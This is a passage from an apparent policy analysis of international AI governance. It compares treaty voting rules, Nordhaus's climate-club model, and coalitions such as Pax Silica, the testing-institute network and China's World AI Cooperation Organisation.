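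For AI, one chamber might contain the states that host leading developers or supply essential chip-making equipment, and another all the remaining members. If the first chamber is small, the wording of the voting rule matters a great deal. In a chamber of just the United States and China, each country has a veto if a decision requires a majority in favour, but both must object to block it if the rule only forbids a majority against. If Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, all important to chip production, were added, blocking a decision would take three of the five members.

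Country groups can also become outdated. The climate convention still sorts countries by lists drawn up in 1992, and Zaki and colleagues write that this became an obstacle as large developing economies grew, because the convention had no regular procedure for reassessing them. An AI treaty should therefore state the criteria for each group and the years in which an expert body will apply them. Countries near a boundary will still lobby over their classification, but every few years rather than continually.

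### What AI proposals provide

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published the most concrete plan. It proposes an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and later superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project unless the project approved.

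Votes would follow ownership shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need a two-thirds majority. The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the treaty text in the appendix omits this.

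The omission could let the United States take every major decision by itself. If all shares counted toward the total, its 52% would fall almost 15 points short of two-thirds, and it would need nearly all of the other founders' 15% or some outside help. But if companies bought all of the 23% on offer, without votes, and the project counted only voting shares, the total would shrink to 77. The United States would then hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%. If six of the nine founders also had to approve, it would need five allies regardless of who had bought the shares. An AI treaty with weighted votes should therefore also require a second count in which each member has one vote.

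The plan takes Intelsat as its model, and Intelsat's early practice of lowering the voting threshold when members couldn't agree is worth copying more widely. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If 60 days passed without agreement on the budget, contracts or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions while they argued their case, but they couldn't block them permanently on their own. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. An AI body could similarly let its majority for technical updates fall from three-fourths to two-thirds after two months without agreement.

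| Treaty or plan | Rule for the most important decisions | Who can block them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Every Party must accept an amendment | Any Party |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | American votes plus 12.5% | United States |
| ITER, a nuclear fusion project | Unanimity on the budget, new members and amendments | Any member |
| Forethought's draft | Two-thirds of weighted votes, in one version also two-thirds of founders | United States |
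| Ozone treaty adjustments | Two-thirds, with majorities of developed and developing countries | Nobody |

ITER is the only one of these projects that the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU run together. It weights votes by contribution, giving the EU about 45% and each of the six other members about 9%, but so many subjects require unanimity that the weights seldom affect important decisions.

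In Forethought's survey of voting rules, weighted votes are common in development banks and commodity organisations, where members put in money or trade a measurable product, and most UN agencies use majorities of equal votes. Forethought describes the survey as a rough note that took about 20 hours and relied partly on conversations with language models, but the broad pattern is still useful. It suggests that weighted votes suit a project that builds AI with its members' capital, but suit a regulator much less, because a country that contributes nothing may still suffer from an accident.

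### Whether the United States and China would accept being outvoted

Many diplomats would reject majority voting, arguing that neither the United States nor China will let other countries outvote it on a technology that both regard as vital to their security. This objection is largely right about core duties, and a treaty that ignored it would probably lose both countries.

However, this claim is wrong as a generalization about the two powers. Both belong to the ozone treaty, where they sit in different groups and neither can block an adjustment alone. They have also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. And both are in the WTO, where a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

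Their later conduct is less encouraging. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the chemical weapons treaty let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. At the WTO, the United States resented the appeals body's rulings but could not vote them down. Appointing judges required consensus, however, so it blocked every appointment until, in December 2019, the body had too few judges to hear a case. A great power that has accepted binding decisions will look for whatever veto the treaty has left it. The negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore need voting rules for appointments and budgets too.

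The American government signed the 1994 agreement that created the Seabed Authority's chambers and guaranteed the United States a Council seat, but the Senate never approved the treaty. Separate approval by groups therefore seems to have satisfied the negotiators. Seabed mining is nonetheless often given as a case of the United States refusing to be outvoted, and Forethought attributes the country's absence from the Authority to the lack of weighted voting.

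Forethought answers the objection by limiting what the votes cover. It argues that an international project could deliver most of its benefits if other countries had meaningful influence over only a few decisions, and that the United States could run everything else. That might persuade the United States, but it offers China very little. China would not be a founder, and even if it bought the entire 23% on sale, it would fall short of the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. It would also need the project's permission to train its own most advanced models.

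A treaty meant for both countries would have to treat them alike. Each could have a veto over new core duties, while technical updates, admissions, appointments and budgets could go to a grouped vote that neither could block alone. Each could also leave after a year's notice, so a lost vote would not bind it permanently. Some governments will dislike giving two countries a privilege that the other members lack, although under consensus the two would have a veto over every decision.

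If Washington or Beijing still refused, negotiators would do better to give up the vote on inspections first. The two governments could arrange visits to each other's laboratories by separate agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear missiles in 1987, but could not easily make up for testing standards that were three years old because one member had refused every update.

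## Small coalitions of willing states

A minilateral coalition is a small group of states that acts together without waiting for universal agreement. The smallest possible one would have two members, as it would if the United States and China arranged laboratory visits between themselves. A government that dislikes the plan stays outside the coalition, so it cannot block the others. How much the coalition achieves depends largely on how it treats outsiders.

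In the example of the ten states, the nine that want to report AI accidents could publish their reports for everyone and hope that the tenth follows their example. They could also limit the benefit to members by circulating the reports only among themselves, so that the tenth state would have to contribute its own to see them. Or they could penalise outsiders by no longer buying AI services from companies in countries that do not report.

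The tenth state, home to a large AI developer, loses nothing if the other nine only set an example. If they keep the reports to themselves, it loses some information, though its developer may already know more about accidents than the nine combined. A ban on its services would do it a lot of harm, but it could respond with a ban of its own.

### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calculates how large a penalty it would take to change a reluctant government's mind about climate policy. He starts from free-riding, which arises because a country pays for its own emission cuts but most of the benefit goes to other countries. In the simplest version of his model, a government that considers only its own interests sets a carbon price equal to the global damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by its share of the world economy. If a tonne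 does $25 of damage, a country with a tenth of the world economy charges its emitters $2.50. The average across all countries is about 12% of the efficient price, or roughly $3.

Two countries can both gain by agreeing on a carbon price that reflects the climate damage to both. But each additional member raises the joint price further above what a government would choose alone, which makes leaving more attractive. Ten identical countries would end up as five separate pairs, with an average price only a fifth of the efficient one. Without penalties, coalitions either stay small or require little of their members, which Nordhaus calls the "small coalition paradox".

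Members of the proposed club keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, using a tax or tradable permits. They also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was released in making them. A tariff on carbon content alone would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

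Nordhaus gives the American case as an example. The minimum price is $25, and all the other high-income countries have joined.

| Tariff on non-members | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out and benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts. With a tariff, it does better by joining, mostly because it can then gain from taxing outsiders' goods and avoid losses from having its own goods taxed.

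The full model divides the world into 15 regions and tests four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

| Minimum price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | About 2% for full participation |
| $25 | 18% | About 2% for full participation |
| $50 | 36% | 5% to achieve over 90% of the possible gains |
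| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a carbon price of $100, many regions preferred to pay the tariff, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff does not. At medium tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 club because so few regions joined. An AI coalition could easily face the same problem. A government that thinks its security depends on leading in AI will see restraint as a serious risk, and a tariff of a few percent will not persuade it to accept that risk.

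### Retaliation, trade law and fairness

The model's least realistic assumption is that outsiders do not retaliate. In the shipping talks, the United States threatened port fees and sanctions against governments that supported the net-zero framework. It was using the threat of penalties, the club's own method, to discourage states from joining a climate agreement. A club that leaves out the largest economy may face heavier penalties than it imposes.

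Nordhaus wants to change trade law so that it allows the tariff and forbids retaliation. But the tariff would break two basic WTO rules, which require a member to treat all other members alike and to stay within the maximum tariffs it has promised. An amendment to either rule takes effect only after every WTO member has accepted it, including the reluctant governments that the club is meant to get around.

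Poor countries would have reason to object to a single minimum carbon price, since they did little to cause climate change. Nordhaus would exempt countries until they reached middle income, but he leaves out payments between members because bargaining over money can break up a coalition. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third 80. In his model, South Africa and a region he calls Eurasia often lose because their economies use a lot of carbon, so they must either make expensive emissions cuts or pay the tariff. Nordhaus presents the club as an illustration of how penalties work, not as a draft treaty, and warns at length about the danger to open trade.

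The ozone treaty shows that a narrower penalty can work. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and it banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country has since joined. The ban covered only the products the treaty regulated, so it was easier to justify than a tariff on all goods. Cheap substitutes and money for developing countries also helped, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the ban.

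### What climate coalitions did after COP30

The coalitions that formed after COP30 in Belém rely on example and shared work, and none penalises outsiders. When the Parties could not agree to include a fossil-fuel roadmap in the final decision, the Brazilian presidency promised to write one, and another on ending deforestation. Governments did not have to approve either roadmap and do not have to follow them. Brazil had its fossil-fuel roadmap ready for COP31, where Carbon Brief found growing coalitions of countries promoting such plans.

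Colombia and the Netherlands held a separate conference on moving away from fossil fuels in Santa Marta, Colombia, from 24 to 29 April 2026. Delegates came from 57 countries, but only 27 sent a minister, deputy minister or ambassador, according to IISD (2026). *Co-Host Takeaways on the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026) puts the participants' share of the world economy at about a third. The United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia were absent. China and India mine more than 60% of the world's coal, and the other three pump about 40% of its oil.

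IISD's *What Happened in Santa Marta?* reports that the participants agreed to work on national and regional roadmaps, trade policy, and the debts and subsidies that keep countries dependent on fossil fuels. They set no date for any country to stop producing these fuels. Newsday (2026) reports that finance was one of the biggest obstacles. Mongabay's *Santa Marta report by 57 nations defines rapid fossil fuel transition path* (2026) describes the outcome report, which the organisers published in London two months later. Ireland and a Pacific island state are due to host a second conference in early 2027. The Government of the Netherlands' *Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels conference concludes with 5 key deliverables* (2026) names Vanuatu as the co-host, although a minister from Tuvalu posed with the hosts and an Irish official at the close of the first conference.

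Colombia, one of the process's founders, had withdrawn by COP31, but the other governments carried on without it. At a COP, a single objector could have stopped the same work.

At COP31, about 80 countries endorsed a target of getting 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035. The target is demanding, since electricity now supplies about a fifth. But it is a worldwide figure with no national shares, so no single government can be said to have missed it. Because it sets no limit on oil or gas production, a large producer could also sign it without changing its plans. Saudi Arabia had seemed content with similar wording in the Antalya Pact.

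These efforts have many members and light duties, broadly as the small coalition paradox predicts. But the model leaves out some reasons to act alone. The hosts in Santa Marta pointed to the hostilities in the Strait of Hormuz, which had disrupted oil and gas supplies. An importer that replaces oil with its own solar power protects itself from the next disruption, whatever other countries do.

### The main AI coalitions in late 2026

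Four groups of states now work together on AI, with very different aims.

| Coalition | Members | What members do together | How it decides | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process | The G7 countries and the EU, with over 50 supporting governments | Issue guidance for AI developers and collect their reports | Agreement among all G7 members | Almost nothing |
| Network of AI testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Develop and compare tests of AI models | Agreement among the institutes | Unpublished methods and results |
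| Pax Silica | 24 in June 2026 | Secure the supply of chips, minerals and equipment | Informally, under US leadership | Projects and investment; indirectly, chips |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 38 founding members | Train specialists, match suppliers with buyers, coordinate standards | Consensus, with a two-thirds last-resort vote | Training places and project money |

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October it adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations. Since 2025 the OECD has published developers' own accounts of how they follow the code, with 20 organisations taking part in the first round. Anyone can use the code, so the G7 mostly sets an example.

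The testing institutes cooperate more closely. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In joint exercises, the institutes ran the same tests on the same models and found that small differences in method could change the results. Developers voluntarily give some members access to new models before release. Countries outside the network, such as China, see only what the institutes choose to publish.

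The United States launched Pax Silica, a group focused on supply chains, in December 2025 with eight partners, which Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. Ten more signed in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the European Commission signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told IANS (*AI security*, 2026) that the group "remains very flexible" and would expand in ways that made sense for it. He cited projects including $50 million for a logistics platform in Panama, an economic security zone in the Philippines and a manufacturing course with Stanford University. The National (2026) reports that partners that ship AI products through Panama are to use the platform.

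In June, thirty-five countries signed a statement on AI from Helberg's group that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A coalition of the willing can therefore form to resist safety rules as well as to adopt them.

China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is the only one of the four with a treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. None of the nine founders of Pax Silica is on the list. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*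 (2026) reports that China became the first member to approve the treaty in November, when WAICO had 38 founding members. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications.

WAICO's Council can decide by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, a rule the climate convention never adopted. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras warns that very few states could decide for the whole organisation (Magliveras (2026)). With 38 members, the Council needs 26 present for a quorum. If all 26 vote, 18 can pass a decision, which is less than half the membership. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would suffice among the original 29 members, but the correct figure is 14, since two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is more than 13. If the organisation started with three members, two could meet, and one vote would pass a decision if the other member abstained.

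China could therefore lose a vote in an organisation it founded. This is further evidence that a great power will sometimes accept majority voting, though China risks little here. WAICO covers only civilian AI, its functions are mostly cooperation and coordination, and many of its members want Chinese technology. Its headquarters will also be in Shanghai, which gives China influence that does not depend on votes.

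### How the veto returns inside a coalition

Small coalitions let willing states act without waiting for holdouts, which is why supporters argue that they solve the holdout problem. But being able to act does not give a coalition control over the risk. A coalition without the United States and China has few leading developers to regulate.

Suppose there are ten leading developers, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. State A hosts six of them, state B hosts two, and several smaller states host the other two. A strict testing rule cuts a developer's chance to 0.2%, and a weaker one cuts it to 0.5%.

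| Who applies which rule | Developers covered | Chance of at least one catastrophe a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 9.6% |
| Smaller states, strict rule | 2 | 8.1% |
| Smaller states and A, weaker rule | 8 | 5.8% |
| Smaller states and A, strict rule | 8 | 3.5% |
| Everyone, strict rule | 10 | 2.0% |

The smaller states can adopt the strict rule immediately, but it hardly reduces the danger without State A. If A will join only under the weaker rule, they should accept it, because 5.8% is better than 8.1%. State A then has the same power inside the coalition that a holdout has under consensus, even without a formal veto.

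Something similar may have happened in the network of testing institutes. The United States removed "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, and the network dropped the word six months later. The timing is only suggestive, because other members had reasons to want a more technical name. But a network that tests advanced models would lose a great deal if the American institute left, and the other members presumably knew that.

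Nordhaus notes that the climate model leaves out the possibility of a threshold beyond which damage becomes unlimited. Many different combinations of countries could keep the world below such a threshold, and groups of countries would have reason to join and leave the club. Each government would prefer that others exercise the restraint. Catastrophic AI risk resembles this threshold problem more than it resembles a steady increase in warming, so the stable clubs in Nordhaus's results are weak evidence that an AI club would be stable.

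A coalition without state A can still share accident reports among its members. It can also publish better tests, which state A's developers may use because using them is cheaper than developing their own.

### Chips and market access

Countries without a leading AI developer can influence those that have one if they control something the developers need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies essential materials and equipment, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory, and Taiwan manufactures most of the best processors. In principle, these four could sell only to countries whose developers accept safety tests.

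In practice they are unlikely to use this power against the United States. All four depend on it for their defence, and their chip industries use American technology that Washington can restrict. The Elcano Royal Institute adds that Europe has a weak bargaining position because it has no common semiconductor policy. The US-led Pax Silica organises the supplies of its members, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so any pressure is likely to fall on China.

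That pressure has limits too. Export controls can slow a rival, but they also give it a strong reason to make its own chips. And a penalty changes a government's behaviour only if complying would end it. The American chip controls exist mainly to slow China's progress in advanced computing, and they include no commitment to let Beijing buy the chips if it adopted strict safety tests. A club of the kind Nordhaus describes would have to promise access to states that comply, and keep that promise.

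Market access is easier to use. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that sell AI in Europe wherever they are based, so it reaches American developers without their government's consent. Developers would find it costly to abandon a group of large markets with the same rules. But a developer can release a dangerous model elsewhere or use it only internally, and European customers can't influence either decision. The US government could also retaliate with tariffs, as it threatened to do in 2025 against countries whose digital rules it considered discriminatory.

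### The objection from excluded states

Many governments object that a few countries should not make rules for a technology that affects everyone. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

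China uses the same objection. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's contrast between WAICO, which is open to every state, and an American approach of export controls and exclusive small groups. The contrast is fair on entry rules. But WAICO also operates outside the UN, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, and its members are about a fifth of the world's states. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these members have nearly half the world's population, although 40% is closer. SESEC also asks whether an open organisation will produce real pluralism or just spread Chinese standards.

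The seriousness of the objection depends on how a coalition affects outsiders. Nine countries that promise to test their own companies' models need nobody else's permission, just as a country needs none to pass a law. If they shared safety information only with one another, outsiders could reasonably complain, because people outside the coalition face the same accidents. The objection is strongest when members restrict trade. For instance, a ban on chip sales to countries without approved testing would harm Ghana, although it has no leading developer and had no part in writing the tests.

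A coalition can answer some of this by publishing its entry conditions, admitting any state that meets them and helping poorer countries to do so. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) describes China's offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, which partly serves this purpose. Western coalitions have less to offer, and a government choosing between a code of conduct and free training for its engineers will probably choose the training.

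### Whether coalitions help or weaken universal talks

Critics also fear that coalitions draw effort away from talks that include every state. Small foreign ministries have few AI specialists, and each new forum takes up some of their time. Powerful states can choose whichever forum suits them. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and four months later it gathered 35 signatures for its own statement on AI policy.

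The climate coalitions do not seem to have drawn governments' effort away from the COP. Governments that went to Santa Marta still fought over fossil-fuel wording in Antalya, and they planned roadmaps that would feed into the UN process. But when supporters tried to bring the coalition's work back into the universal text, some countries threatened to reject a text that endorsed Brazil's voluntary roadmap, and others threatened to reject one that did not.

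Coalitions may do more for universal talks when they supply something that other countries can use without endorsing the coalition. For example, a regulator in Brazil can adopt a testing method whether or not its government likes the institutes that developed it. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), based on 714 policy documents by the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, similarly recommends cooperation in specific fields over a comprehensive agreement on principles. Policy documents are better evidence of what organisations want than of what governments will do, but the advice fits the testing institutes' record of running joint tests while summit declarations became vaguer.

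The greater danger for AI is that the coalitions harden into two blocs. WAICO's treaty commits it to promoting convergence with the UN's work, and Magliveras expects its output to influence that work if it produces serious rules. If Pax Silica's members and WAICO's members each arrive at the UN's AI dialogue with an agreed position, negotiators will have fewer parties to satisfy, but each bloc will find it harder to concede. Some overlap in membership would help. The testing institutes could start by inviting a Chinese counterpart to a joint exercise on a model that anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal secrets.
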